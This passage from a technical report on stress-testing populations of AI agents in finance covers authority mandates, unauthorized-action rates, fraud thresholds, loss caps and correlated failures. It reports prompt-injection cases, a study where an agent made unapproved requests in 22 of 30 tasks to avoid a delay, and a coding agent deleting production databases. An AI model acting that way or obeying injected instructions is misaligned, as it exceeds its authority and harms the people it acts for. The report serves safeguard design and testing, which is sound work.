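
Several firms may plan to cover a surge with the same outside contractor. If five firms like the one in the queue example each have staff for 1,500 tasks an hour and a contract for 3,500 more, each has a surge ratio of 1 and passes. But the contractor may be able to handle only 7,000 tasks an hour in total, because it doesn't expect all its clients to call at once.

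If a common fault hits all five firms, the contractor can handle 1,400 tasks an hour for each of them. Each firm then has a capacity of 2,900 tasks an hour and a surge ratio of 1.7. After four hours, 8,400 tasks are waiting at each firm, and the longest wait is almost three hours. None of the five individual tests would have shown a queue.

Such a fault is plausible because the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the UK survey. One firm could pay the contractor for priority access to its staff, but the other firms would get less of the staff's time.

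The same double counting can happen inside a firm if its plans for a cyberattack, a branch closure and an agent failure all rely on the same 50 employees. A tester can detect it by asking every firm to name the people or contractors it counts as surge capacity, adding up the claims on each, and comparing each total with what that person or contractor can supply.

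## Unauthorized actions and transactions

An agent that misses a handover and carries on alone may take an unauthorized action, which is any action outside the authority given by its principal (the person or firm it acts for). Such an action counts even if it causes no loss, so a tester can't rely on the accounts to find it and has to compare what the agent did with what its principal allowed.

### Authority in testable terms

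"Buy whatever the kitchens need" may be clear enough for an experienced employee, but a tester can't tell which purchases break it. Suppose that a restaurant chain gives its purchasing agent this mandate instead:

| Term | Mandate | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegated | The purchasing manager | The agent raises its own limit because a chef asks it to |
| What | Buying kitchen supplies | It buys a laptop |
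| Up to which amount | $2,000 per order, $10,000 per week | It places an order for $2,001 |
| To whom | 12 approved suppliers | It pays a supplier that isn't on the list |
| For how long | Until March 31 | It places an order on April 1 |
| Whether it may pass the authority on | Other agents may compare prices but not order | A price-comparison agent places an order |

A tester can check each row against the agent's log. The weekly limit is there to stop an agent from splitting a $60,000 purchase into 30 permitted orders. The manager may also withdraw the mandate before March 31, so the tester should withdraw it mid-task and count the orders the agent still places.

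Srivastava (2026) calls this kind of specification an authority envelope in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy, restrict or stop an AI system. The envelope covers the tools an agent may use, the actions that need human approval, how the agent may use its memory, and how many times authority may pass from one agent to another. No agent may delegate authority it doesn't have.

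That last rule isn't enough for a population. If an agent with $2,000 left to spend authorizes three others to spend $2,000 each, none of them has more authority than the first agent had, but together they can spend $6,000. The limit has to apply to their combined spending.

### Four cases to count separately

Several different events can look like an unauthorized purchase:

- **Outside the mandate:** the agent pays a supplier that isn't on the approved list.
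- **Permitted but unwanted:** the agent orders 400 kg of flour from an approved supplier, within its spending limit, when the manager wanted 40 kg.
- **Fraud by an outsider:** a criminal steals the agent's password and places orders with it.
- **Blocked attempt:** the agent tries to place a $5,000 order, and the payment system refuses it.

Only the payment to the unlisted supplier is a completed unauthorized action by the agent. The flour order is a mistake that tighter enforcement of the same limits would not have stopped, so the remedy is better instructions or a better agent. The tester can estimate how common such orders are by asking managers to review a sample. Srivastava also separates this kind of harm from technical failures, because a system can meet every stated requirement and still do damage.

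Fraud is harder to classify when an outsider manipulates the agent. If a criminal hides an instruction in a web page and the agent obeys it by paying an unlisted supplier, the agent has broken its mandate, and the tester should record the attack as the cause. If the agent instead pays a false $900 invoice from an approved supplier, it has stayed within its mandate and the case is fraud.

Blocked attempts show what the agents would do if the safeguard failed. Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Hidden instructions make it request a refund above its limit in 3 of 20 trials. The operator then adds a check on a separate server, and none of 60 forced attempts succeeds. The agent still makes the requests, so counting only completed refunds would show a large improvement even though the agent is as easy to fool as before. The daily report in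 Srivastava's example includes both attempted and completed refunds.

### Per action, per task or per dollar

To compare populations of different sizes, a tester has to choose a denominator for the number or value of unauthorized actions, and that choice can reverse the ranking. In this example, no task contains more than one unauthorized payment.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 100,000 |
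| Actions | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Total payments | $50 million | $50 million |
| Unauthorized payments | 200 | 100 |
| Value of unauthorized payments | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Rate per action | **0.01%** | 0.02% |
| Rate per task | 0.2% | **0.1%** |
| Rate per dollar | **0.02%** | 0.1% |

Population A does better than B per action and per dollar, but worse per task. A's rate per action is low because it takes 20 steps to complete a task that B completes in five. An operator could lower the rate further by having agents check their files more often, which adds harmless actions to the denominator.

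The rate per task is harder to manipulate and easier for a customer to understand. The rate per dollar is better for payments, because it gives a $50,000 transfer more weight than a $5 one. But a data leak adds nothing to the rate per dollar, and a few large, legitimate transfers can make it look low. A tester should use the rate per dollar for payments and the rate per task for other actions, and publish the raw counts with both.

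The denominator should also include only work that the agents influenced. Suppose a firm makes a million payments a year, its agents handle 50,000 of them, and 25 of those are unauthorized. The agents' rate is 0.05%, but the firm could report 0.0025% by dividing by all its payments. Srivastava requires a stated denominator for every rate and separates a firm's total business from the part that AI influences.

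### Payment fraud thresholds

Payment rules contain the nearest thing to a working hurdle for unauthorized actions. EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments, which means that payers confirm their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a payment provider may skip this step for a payment that it assesses as low-risk, but only while its fraud rate is no higher than a reference rate:

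| Payments up to | Reference rate for cards | Reference rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

This exemption does not cover payments above €500. The provider calculates its fraud rate every quarter:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments of the same type.

A provider with €200 million of card payments and €100,000 of fraud has a rate of 0.05%, so it can skip authentication for card payments up to €250. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money. If the rate stays above the reference rate for a given payment size for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments of that size until its rate has been low enough for a full quarter.

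A regulator could limit the payments agents make without human approval according to how many of their payments are unauthorized, measured by value. The limit might be $500 per payment while unauthorized payments stay below a set share of total value, and $100 if they exceed it. An operator whose agents exceeded that share could keep running them, but would have to add human checks and have enough staff to do them.

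The reference rates may change. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, under which the EBA would write new authentication standards.

The card network Visa instead divides the combined number of fraud reports and customer disputes by the number of settled payments made without a physical card. Since April 2026, its threshold for an "excessive" merchant in the US, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region has been 1.5%, down from 2.2%, provided the merchant has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. Disputes include complaints about goods that never arrived, so the ratio also counts some purchases that the customer authorized. It isn't comparable with the EU rate, which is a share of the value of transactions rather than their number.

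The minimum of 1,500 reports keeps a small merchant from being flagged over a few complaints. It could also exempt a hundred merchants with 1,000 reports each, even if they all used the same faulty agent. Visa partly addresses this by applying a lower threshold to each acquirer, the bank or processor that handles card payments for many merchants.

Neither measure is designed for a sudden failure. Suppose agents make payments at a constant rate and, for one hour, 5% of the value they send is unauthorized. A 90-day quarter has 2,160 hours, so the failure adds only 5% ÷ 2,160, or about 0.0023%, to the quarterly rate. With no other fraud, the population would meet even the EU's strictest reference rate. A stress test should calculate the rate during the shock.

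### What happened when researchers removed a safeguard

In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured attempts and completed actions separately. Their control system, QuantHarness, limits the tools that an agent developing trading strategies can use at each stage. In each of 30 tasks, the agent could avoid an artificial delay by requesting a data-preparation step before it had approval. It made the unapproved request in 22 tasks.

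The researchers then processed the same 22 requests with and without QuantHarness's check. All 22 created files without the check and none did with it, so the check must account for the difference. But creating a file is much less serious than sending money, and 22 blocked requests are too few to prove that a safeguard almost never fails.

The attempt rate of 73% may be more important for a stress tester. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had little to gain by breaking the rule. But every task gave it an opportunity to break the rule, so the figure is a rate per opportunity and is weak evidence of how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary work.

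Mao and colleagues tested whether an agent's work could change after approval. In 14 tasks, they replaced a strategy after it was approved but before the system locked it as final. An identity check caught all 14 replacements, and without the check all 14 went through. A similar test for payments would change the account number on an invoice after a manager has approved it. A tester should also try changing the amount and the recipient, because a log that shows only "approved" would make the altered payment look authorized.

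Enforcing limits on tools didn't reduce useful work. In normal runs, agents completed all 30 tasks correctly with the limits and 23 without them. Agents without the limits also had less guidance about which tools to use, which probably explains part of the gap.

### R-BED's measures and its rule for human approval

An agent can reach the right result by unauthorized means. A refund may be correct even though the agent read another customer's account to process it. Srivastava therefore evaluates the whole sequence of actions, which he calls the trajectory, with eight measures. Six count things that should rarely or never happen:

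- unauthorized actions
- consequential actions without the required approval
- irreversible actions without human approval
- side effects outside the envelope
- breaches of the rules on delegation
- consequential actions influenced by untrusted material in the agent's memory.

The other two count desirable behavior: recovering correctly after a planted failure and handing a task to a human when the rules require it. Srivastava doesn't combine the eight into a single score, so good recovery can't offset irreversible actions.

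Under R-BED, a human approval step counts as a safeguard only after a test with planted errors at a realistic workload. If the reviewer can't block or reverse the action, the step fails outright. The tester must also record how often reviewers reject correct actions, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. For serious risks, the team that runs the agent can't rely on its own measurement.

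This rule fits the evidence on how people review agents' work under load, but Srivastava says that nobody has empirically validated R-BED as a whole and that every figure in the refund example is invented. The list of measures is useful for deciding what to record, but not for deciding what level of performance is safe.

### Unauthorized actions without a financial loss

Suppose the restaurant chain's agent sends a false report about a supplier to a food-safety agency's website in July, and the chain doesn't discover it until September. The report costs the chain nothing, so a rate per dollar omits it. The breach is still serious, because it could divert inspectors from real dangers or damage an honest supplier. A tester who calculates July's rate of unauthorized actions in August also misses it. Rates for recent months should therefore be provisional, and testers should revise them as they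 discover new cases.

This example also shows that the definition of authority is incomplete, because a principal can't permit an agent to do something the principal has no right to do. The purchasing manager couldn't have authorized the false report or a login to a competitor's ordering system. A mandate should therefore include the limits set by law and by the rights of outsiders, as well as the principal's own limits.

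A stress test can also harm outsiders. If it gives thousands of agents a false price or an impossible task, they could send real orders and messages to people who never agreed to take part. Running the test on copies of websites and payment systems prevents this, although agents may behave differently if they notice the copies aren't real.

### The FCA's planned framework

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, is working on rules that could make it easier to check what an agent is authorized to do. Its board commissioned *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) to examine how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* describes five roles for humans, ranging from an operator, who uses AI as a tool, to an observer, who lets AI act continuously within agreed limits. An approver falls between the two and authorizes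 each action the AI prepares. A tester can check an approver's agent against a record of individual decisions, but can check an observer's agent only against the agreed limits. If those limits are vague, the tester cannot identify an unauthorized action.

One of Mills's seven recommendations is to build the foundations for agentic finance, in which AI agents carry out financial tasks for people. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, each agent would have its own verifiable identity, so that a firm could tell which agent was acting, for whom and with what authority. Consumers could give agents limited, revocable authority that others could verify. The UK doesn't yet define an agent's identity, and Mills warns that competing industry standards may not work together.

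In October 2026, the FCA announced that it would develop a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The following month it published expectations for firms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), firms should work out how to recognize a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liability they would take on. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules, even if another company supplies the AI.

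The FCA said in March that it would consider whether agents' payments need new regulation, and it plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers. The industry has not settled questions of consent and liability (Payment Expert, 2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent and authorization.

The FCA does not appear to have proposed a maximum rate of unauthorized actions, but its framework could make it possible to calculate how often they occur. If an agent pays $3,000 and no reliable record shows its spending limit, a tester can't tell whether the payment was unauthorized. When agents from several firms take part in one transaction, the tester also needs to know which agent acted for whom.

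### Where zero is a sensible hurdle

Whether a pass mark of zero unauthorized actions makes sense depends mainly on whether the actions can be undone. Zero is attractive because no one wants to approve a higher number. Srivastava sorts actions into four classes of reversibility, R0 to R3. The examples and pass marks in this table are illustrative.

| Class | Example of an unauthorized action | Possible hurdle |
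|---|---|---|
| R0: no external effect | Saving a draft order in a restricted folder | A maximum rate per task |
| R1: automatically reversible | Making a booking that the system can cancel for free | A maximum rate per task |
| R2: reversible with effort or compensation | Paying the wrong supplier, which then has to refund the money | A maximum share of value, lower for large payments |
| R3: irreversible | Publishing confidential medical records | Zero completed actions |

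A pass mark of zero unauthorized actions makes large populations more likely to fail, even if their agents are just as reliable. If each task has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an unauthorized action, a population that completes 10,000 tasks has a 1% chance of at least one, and a population that completes a million has a 63% chance. This is reasonable for irreversible actions, because the larger population is more likely to cause permanent harm. But it would also fail most large populations over trivial actions, such as a booking that the system can cancel in a second.

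Zero is also more realistic when the agent can't access what it would need for the action, such as the medical records in the table. If the agent needs that access to do its job, a person could approve every release, but that would increase the fallback share.

Some prohibitions should be absolute even when people can undo the effects. For example, no benefit to the operator could justify allowing false reports to public agencies. Srivastava doesn't let a business benefit offset a breach of such a prohibition, and counts a single observed breach as a failure. A pass requires more than a test without breaches. In the refund example, the ban on completed unauthorized refunds remains unresolved after 60 blocked attempts because there is no evidence from realistic operation, so the agent gets only a limited trial on 5% of customer requests for 30 days.

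A pass mark of zero blocked attempts would be counterproductive, because an operator could meet it by recording fewer attempts and could fail because its logs were thorough. The tester should instead set a rate of blocked attempts that triggers an investigation, and count the attempts with tools that the operator doesn't control.

A pass mark of zero doesn't suit the remaining cases either. Users' wishes are often unclear, so even a very good agent will sometimes make a permitted purchase that its user didn't want. A firm could eliminate fraud committed through agents by refusing all agent payments, but it would also lose the legitimate ones. Even the EU's strictest reference rate allows €50 of fraud for every €1 million in credit transfers.

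The classes leave some judgment to the tester. A $50 transfer that the bank can't recall could count as R3, or as R2 because the firm can compensate the customer. An operator who made that choice after the test could turn a fail into a pass. The tester should therefore assign every type of action to a class before the test, based on what would happen if the safeguards failed.

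## Losses and loss caps

A tester can use the total money a population lost after the shock as an outcome metric. An operator can also set a loss cap beforehand, which limits how much an agent, a firm's agents or a whole platform can lose or spend in a period. If a bakery gives its purchasing agent a prepaid card with $500 on it, and the agent pays a false invoice for $320, the cap is $500 and the loss is $320.

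### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Suppose that a tester runs the same shock ten times and the population loses these amounts, from the best run to the worst:

$0, $0, $0, $1,000, $1,000, $2,000, $2,000, $3,000, $10,000, $90,000.

Value at risk is the loss that only a chosen share of outcomes exceed. At the 80% level that share is 20%, or two runs in ten, so the value at risk is $3,000. Expected shortfall is the average loss across those worst cases. Here the two worst runs lost $10,000 and $90,000, so the expected shortfall is $50,000. With a hurdle of $20,000, the population passes on value at risk and fails on expected shortfall. If the worst run had lost $900,000, the value at risk would still be $3,000, but the expected shortfall would be $455,000.

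When a tester combines populations, their joint value at risk can also exceed the sum of their separate values at risk. Suppose two unrelated populations each have a 0.8% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise lose nothing. Each has a 99% value at risk of zero, because fewer than 1% of outcomes involve a loss. Together they have about a 1.6% chance of at least one loss, so their combined value at risk is $1 million. Expected shortfall, which never exceeds the sum of the parts, is $800,000 for each population and about $1 million for the pair.

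In the customer-service simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the 99% value at risk without safeguards is $16,764 per session, and the expected shortfall is about $166,000. The worst 1% of sessions therefore contribute about $1,660 of the $1,775 average loss, or 94% of all the money lost.

Both figures exceed the $2,500 limit. As the firm increases human review and its ability to reverse actions together, value at risk falls below the limit, but expected shortfall levels off above it. When losses are measured by value at risk, 53% of combinations meet all four of Nagaraj and Lee's limits, but none would if expected shortfall were used instead.

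Expected shortfall is the better basis for a hurdle, but it needs many runs. The worst 1% of 300 runs is only three runs, so one freak result could decide the test. A tester with 300 runs could average the worst 10% instead, but would need to set the hurdle at a smaller loss because that average includes milder cases.

### A floor under irreversible losses

Nagaraj and Lee also prove a theorem that gives a minimum for expected shortfall when some losses are irreversible. In their example, a catastrophic transfer costs at least $50,000. Under the worst attack scenario they consider, one occurs in about 0.59% of episodes, their term for sessions. The argument is easiest to follow with a million episodes:

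1. About 5,940 episodes contain a catastrophic transfer.
2. Together, these cost at least 5,940 × $50,000 = $297 million.
3. The worst 1% consists of the 10,000 costliest episodes, which must cost at least as much as any other 10,000, including a group that contains all 5,940 catastrophes.
4. Even if the other 4,060 episodes in that group cost nothing, the average is $297 million ÷ 10,000 = $29,700.

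In general,

expected shortfall ≥ minimum cost × probability of catastrophe ÷ share of cases in the tail,

as long as the probability is no greater than the tail's share. If catastrophes are more common than that, they fill the whole tail, and the floor is the minimum cost itself.

The floor is about 12 times the $2,500 limit, and its formula doesn't include review or rollback. The simulated figure is higher, at $147,979, because the median catastrophic transfer is $80,000. Nagaraj and Lee's cheapest acceptable design makes about 99% of these transfers impossible. A firm can do the same calculation before it runs any test if it can estimate how often catastrophes happen and the least that one would cost.

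The result assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation doesn't assume this. Its reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, but they can't examine everything when many actions need review at once. If review stops a share q of catastrophic transfers, the floor is multiplied by 1 − q. The table also multiplies the simulated figure by 1 − q, assuming that reviewers catch large and small transfers equally often.

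| Catastrophic transfers that review stops | Floor | Simulated expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $29,700 | $148,000 |
| 39% | $18,100 | $90,300 |
| 90% | $3,000 | $14,800 |
| 99% | $300 | $1,500 |

Review could in principle replace prevention, but reviewers would have to stop more than 98% of the transfers to bring the simulated figure below the limit. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 39% of the hidden defects, though reviewing payments is a different task. Nagaraj and Lee accept that a firm must defend the assumption for each system. A tester can check it by including irreversible actions among the errors planted for reviewers.

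The theorem takes the $2,500 limit as given. A firm that could afford to compensate its customers might set the limit at $200,000 and pass without preventing any of these transfers.

### Caps on actions, agents, firms and platforms

A cap can apply at several levels. For example, *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a fixed ceiling on the consequences of any action that an agent takes without human approval. The ceiling stays the same however confident the agent is, which is useful because a faulty agent may be very confident.

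Suppose 200 firms each run 500 agents on one platform, and the same fault makes all 100,000 agents lose as much as their limits allow.

| Cap, applied alone | Most that the population can lose in a day |
|---|---|
| $500 per action, with 100 actions a day per agent | $5 billion |
| $10,000 per agent per day | $1 billion |
| $2 million per firm per day | $400 million |
| $50 million for the whole platform per day | $50 million |

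A loss limit of $10,000 may be sensible for a firm with one agent, but it does little to protect a large population from a fault its agents share. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* therefore adds a combined limit for agents that share a model vendor.

A combined cap requires an up-to-date total. If the agents lose $10 million a minute and the total is 30 seconds old, they can exceed the cap by $5 million before anyone stops them. The platform could instead divide the $50 million cap in advance, giving each agent $500, but busy agents would run out while others left their share unused. Without a combined cap, the operator would have to find the fault and halt every agent within five minutes to keep the loss to $50 million.

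The period a loss cap covers matters too. Under a $10,000 daily cap that resets at midnight, an agent can lose $10,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $10,000 two minutes later. A rolling 24-hour cap prevents this.

### When a spending limit does not limit losses

A spending limit caps losses only if the agent can't lose more than it spends. Suppose an agent sells an option for $200 that lets the buyer purchase 100 shares from it at $50 each. If the agent doesn't own the shares and the price rises to $150, it loses $9,800. The loss has no upper limit because the share price can keep rising.

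*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 options-trading systems that use language models and found that 13 could reach unlimited losses. Seventeen could trade without a mandatory human step. Two brokers' products required the customer to approve every order and still allowed unlimited losses, so an approval step does not replace a loss cap. Other systems, including those of Robinhood and Alpaca, could not reach unlimited losses because the broker didn't offer trades that carry them.

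A prepaid account gives much stronger protection. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI models trade real money on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Each model has a separate $10,000 account and can't borrow, transfer funds or put more than 15% of the account into one market. Software checks that the account can cover each trade and its fees. 100 such agents could lose at most $1 million, even if nobody notices a fault.

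Fixed caps can also block useful actions without preventing much loss. *Insuring Every Action* simulated a refund agent and counted wrongly refused requests as losses, along with improper refunds. A fixed cap reduced the average loss only from $302 to $287, although it withheld about a quarter of the agent's authority. A budget that riskier actions used up faster let the agent keep 77% of its authority and cut the loss to $147. The simulation has only five scenarios, but it illustrates how a cap based on an action's size alone can block large legitimate refunds and allow small fraudulent ones.

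Caps also make test results harder to interpret. If a population reaches its $50 million cap in every run, its expected shortfall is $50 million however serious the fault is. The tester should also run the shock in a simulation with the cap switched off, to learn how much the losses depend on the cap.

### Pre-trade limits for brokers

US brokers already have to cap automated trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) market access rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), requires them to have controls that stop orders above preset credit or capital thresholds. The thresholds apply to each customer's combined orders and to the broker's own trading.

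The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leaves the rule's dollar threshold to the broker's reasonable business judgment. But the broker must be able to show why it chose the threshold, how the threshold meaningfully limits its exposure, and how it checks that the amount is still appropriate. An operator of AI agents could document the same things for its caps.

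Large losses can follow when a limit isn't connected to anything that can enforce it, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital. On August 1, 2012, old code on one of its eight order-routing servers kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

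The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million position limit, but exceeding it didn't stop new orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a screen that didn't display the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, though nobody had designed them as alerts. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

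A tester should therefore submit an order above the limit and check that the system rejects it. The problem persisted after 2012. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, still lists firms' failure to set reasonable order limits and capital thresholds among its findings.

### Clearing houses and insurance

A broker's limits restrict losses in advance, while a clearing house also holds money to pay for them. It stands between the two sides of a trade and must cover the loss if one side defaults. International standards require it to hold enough to survive the default of the member that would cause the largest loss in extreme but plausible conditions. Some large or complex clearing houses must hold enough to survive the default of the two members that would cause the largest loss. The clearing house first uses the defaulting member's collateral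 and contribution to a shared fund. It can then use part of its own capital and the other members' contributions.

An agent platform could build a similar fund, but basing its size on the largest members may leave it too small when a fault hits many firms at once. Suppose a severe fault would leave two large firms with unpaid losses of $40 million and $30 million, and 18 smaller firms with $10 million each. A fund sized for the two largest firms would hold $70 million, which is 28% of the $250 million in losses if a common fault hits all 20. If the two large firms and ten of the smaller ones share a model, a fund sized for that model's failure would need $170 million.

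Insurance limits are still small compared with potential losses. In January, Armilla AI (2026) raised the maximum on its AI liability policy, which covers autonomous agents, to $25 million per organization. A firm that lost $1 billion could recover at most 2.5% from such a policy. Trout and colleagues consider a severe AI event with around $100 billion in direct losses. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes this as a scenario rather than a forecast. Covering that amount would take full payouts from 4,000 of Armilla's largest policies.

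Insurance for AI-related losses may also be getting harder to find. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

An insurance payout can depend on how the insurer counts claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan point out that losses from one repeated AI error could count as one claim or many. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake for 400 customers and costs each of them $80,000, or $32 million in total. The policy has a $25 million limit and a $100,000 deductible, which is the part of each claim that the firm pays itself. If the losses count as one claim, the insurer pays $25 million. If they count as 400 claims, each is smaller than the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. A tester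 who counts insurance as protection should ask the insurer in advance how it would count losses from a repeated error.

### The FARSIGHT audit of trading agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined whether published designs for AI trading agents include controls like these. Their framework, FARSIGHT, rates designs on robustness and security. Of 15 academic designs, six received partial credit for containing losses and seven for recovering after a crash, but none received full credit for either. The designs with some form of recovery relied on continuous learning, and none had a procedure that a crash would trigger.

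Wang and Saxena also audited the seven designs with released code and found that none enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. In one, the model could write a stop-loss figure in its report, but no other part of the program acted on it. Another release lacked the risk agent and stop-loss that its paper described. These are research prototypes with no code for sending orders to a broker, so the audit doesn't show that commercial products lack limits, but it matters to anyone who connects one of the prototypes to a real account.

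Wang and Saxena estimated the effect of missing controls by simulating a market with up to 800 agents, each managing 300 shares worth $100 apiece. The agents followed trading decisions that the researchers had measured in three real models. In one scenario, a large sell-off by other traders cut the price by 9.2%. With 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model, the price fell by 17.3%. A hard limit that stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position brought the fall back to 9.2%.

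The type of limit made a large difference. When the halt was replaced with a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed the price down and triggered other agents' stop-losses, so a cap that protects one agent can cause a crash when hundreds of agents have it.

A halted agent still owns its shares, so it can lose more than 3% if the price keeps falling. Halting performs well in this simulation partly because other traders buy whenever the price falls below the shares' true value. Wang and Saxena also tested a permanent 8% fall in that value, and investors still did better with the controls than without them. But a tester who needs a firm upper bound on losses must also limit the size of the position.

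Loss limits can also act too late. After a fake news headline, 6% of runs with 400 agents crashed despite the hard limits, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. A separate rule that froze orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall reduced the average drop from about 9.6% to 1.1%. A simulated version of US exchanges' trading pause never activated in 300 runs with the headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average price that the pause relies on fell as they arrived.

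### Losses that fall on other people

The operator's losses can be a small part of the total. Knight's $460 million loss does not include the effects of its trades on other investors. Those trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, including moves of more than 10% in 37 of them. The SEC found that some other investors received worse prices as a result and others received better ones.

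A tester should add up outsiders' losses without subtracting other people's gains. If one outsider loses $3 million because of a false price and another gains $3 million, the net loss is zero, but the first is still harmed. Losses within the population should be counted the same way, because if one firm's agents lose $50 million to another firm's, the population as a whole loses nothing but the first firm may go bankrupt.

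A cap on the operator's own losses doesn't protect outsiders, and an agent can do great damage without spending anything. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. A spending cap of $1 would not have prevented it. A cap for this kind of harm has to be set in records, accounts or deletions instead of dollars. For example, an operator could let an agent delete at most 100 records a day and keep the backups where the agent can't reach them.

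### The cost of stopping useful work

A low cap limits the damage from a fault, but it also interrupts agents that are working properly. In an hour without a shock, Wang and Saxena's rule against sharp falls halted 400 agents based on Google's Gemini an average of 2.4 times. With the hard limits added, the agents' trading fell from 9.8% to 4.1% of their holdings per hour. Each agent already owned 300 shares, which was the position cap, so it had to sell some before it could buy more. With a cap of 600 shares, the agents traded as much as they did without controls, and the largest price falls changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

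An operator can compare the cost of serious faults with the cost of false halts. Suppose a serious fault occurs once every five years and would cost $200 million without a cap, and each false halt costs $500,000 in lost work.

| Platform cap | False halts per year | Yearly cost of false halts | Yearly loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 12 | $6 million | $30 million | $24 million |
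| $20 million | 52 | $26 million | $36 million | $10 million |

The $20 million cap gives the better result in a stress test but leaves the platform and its users worse off overall. A tester should therefore count false halts in normal operation as well as losses under stress.

A shared cap can also help an attacker, who could stop every agent on the platform by causing $20 million of losses at a single firm. With an additional cap of $2 million per firm, the attacker would have to cause losses at ten firms.

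## Measuring the whole population instead of each firm

Tests of single firms can't show how often many firms fail at once. Suppose 20 firms each have a 5% chance of failing under a certain shock, so that one fails on average. If their failures are independent, the chance that five or more fail together is about 0.3%. If all 20 use the same model and fail exactly when it does, the average is still one firm, but there is a 5% chance that all of them fail together. Testing each firm separately would show the same 5% chance of failure in both cases.

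### How firms pass alone and fail together

A fault shared by many firms can take away the alternatives that make a single firm's failure tolerable. If one pharmacy chain's ordering agents stop working and it runs out of insulin, its customers can go to another chain, unless a bad model update has stopped the agents of all ten chains in the region. A three-day outage may therefore be tolerable when it affects one chain but dangerous when it affects all ten at once.

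In markets, firms can also fail together even when no agent is faulty. A test of one firm usually takes prices as given, but the combined trades of many firms change them. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a stop-loss meant to protect each agent triggered a crash when hundreds of agents had one.

Firms may also rely on the same backup. In the UK's first system-wide exercise, participants generally overestimated how much new repo finance (short-term borrowing secured on bonds) they could get, according to Banque de France and the Bank of England's *System-wide stress testing* (2026). Firms could similarly overestimate their access to a substitute AI model or a contractor's staff if they all plan to use the same one.

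### Why adding agents does not remove the risk

Nagaraj and Lee estimated how much protection, in dollars, each customer-service agent would need against recoverable financial losses at the 99% level.

| Population | Safeguard charge per agent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | $2,245 | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 | About $39,000 |
| 256 agents on one model | $782 | About $200,000 |

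Independent agents seldom have their worst losses at the same time, so the charge per agent falls toward the expected loss of $59 as the population grows. Pooling also lowers the charge for agents that share a model, because some of their losses are still independent, but their charge stops falling at about five times the charge for independent agents. A supervisor who wrongly assumed the agents were independent would ask for $39,000 of protection when the population needed $200,000.

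To explain the remainder, Nagaraj and Lee split each agent's loss into its own part and a part that comes from a common shock. Their example has no currency, so here one unit of harm stands for $1,000. Each agent's own losses average $150, and there is a 3% chance of a shock that costs every agent another $1,000. In a very large population, the agents' own losses average out, so the average loss per agent is almost exactly $1,150 if the shock happens and $150 if it doesn't.

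The worst 5% of cases include the whole 3% with the shock and another 2% without it, so the expected shortfall per agent is

(3 × $1,150 + 2 × $150) ÷ 5 = $750.

The expected loss is only $180. The number of agents doesn't appear in the calculation, so adding agents can't reduce the $750. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave $752.

An operator can reduce the expected shortfall by making the shock rarer or smaller, or by exposing fewer agents to it. Suppose the shock is a faulty update, and the operator catches the fault by giving each update to a tenth of the agents first. The shock then costs an average of $100 per agent across the population, and the expected shortfall drops to $210. The parameters behind both this figure and the $782 are illustrative.

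### Two measures of a population's risk

Nagaraj and Lee propose two measures for a whole population. One adds up the risks of individual agents. For each agent and each type of harm, it calculates

mismatch = harm the agent could do − harm its safeguards could prevent or reverse.

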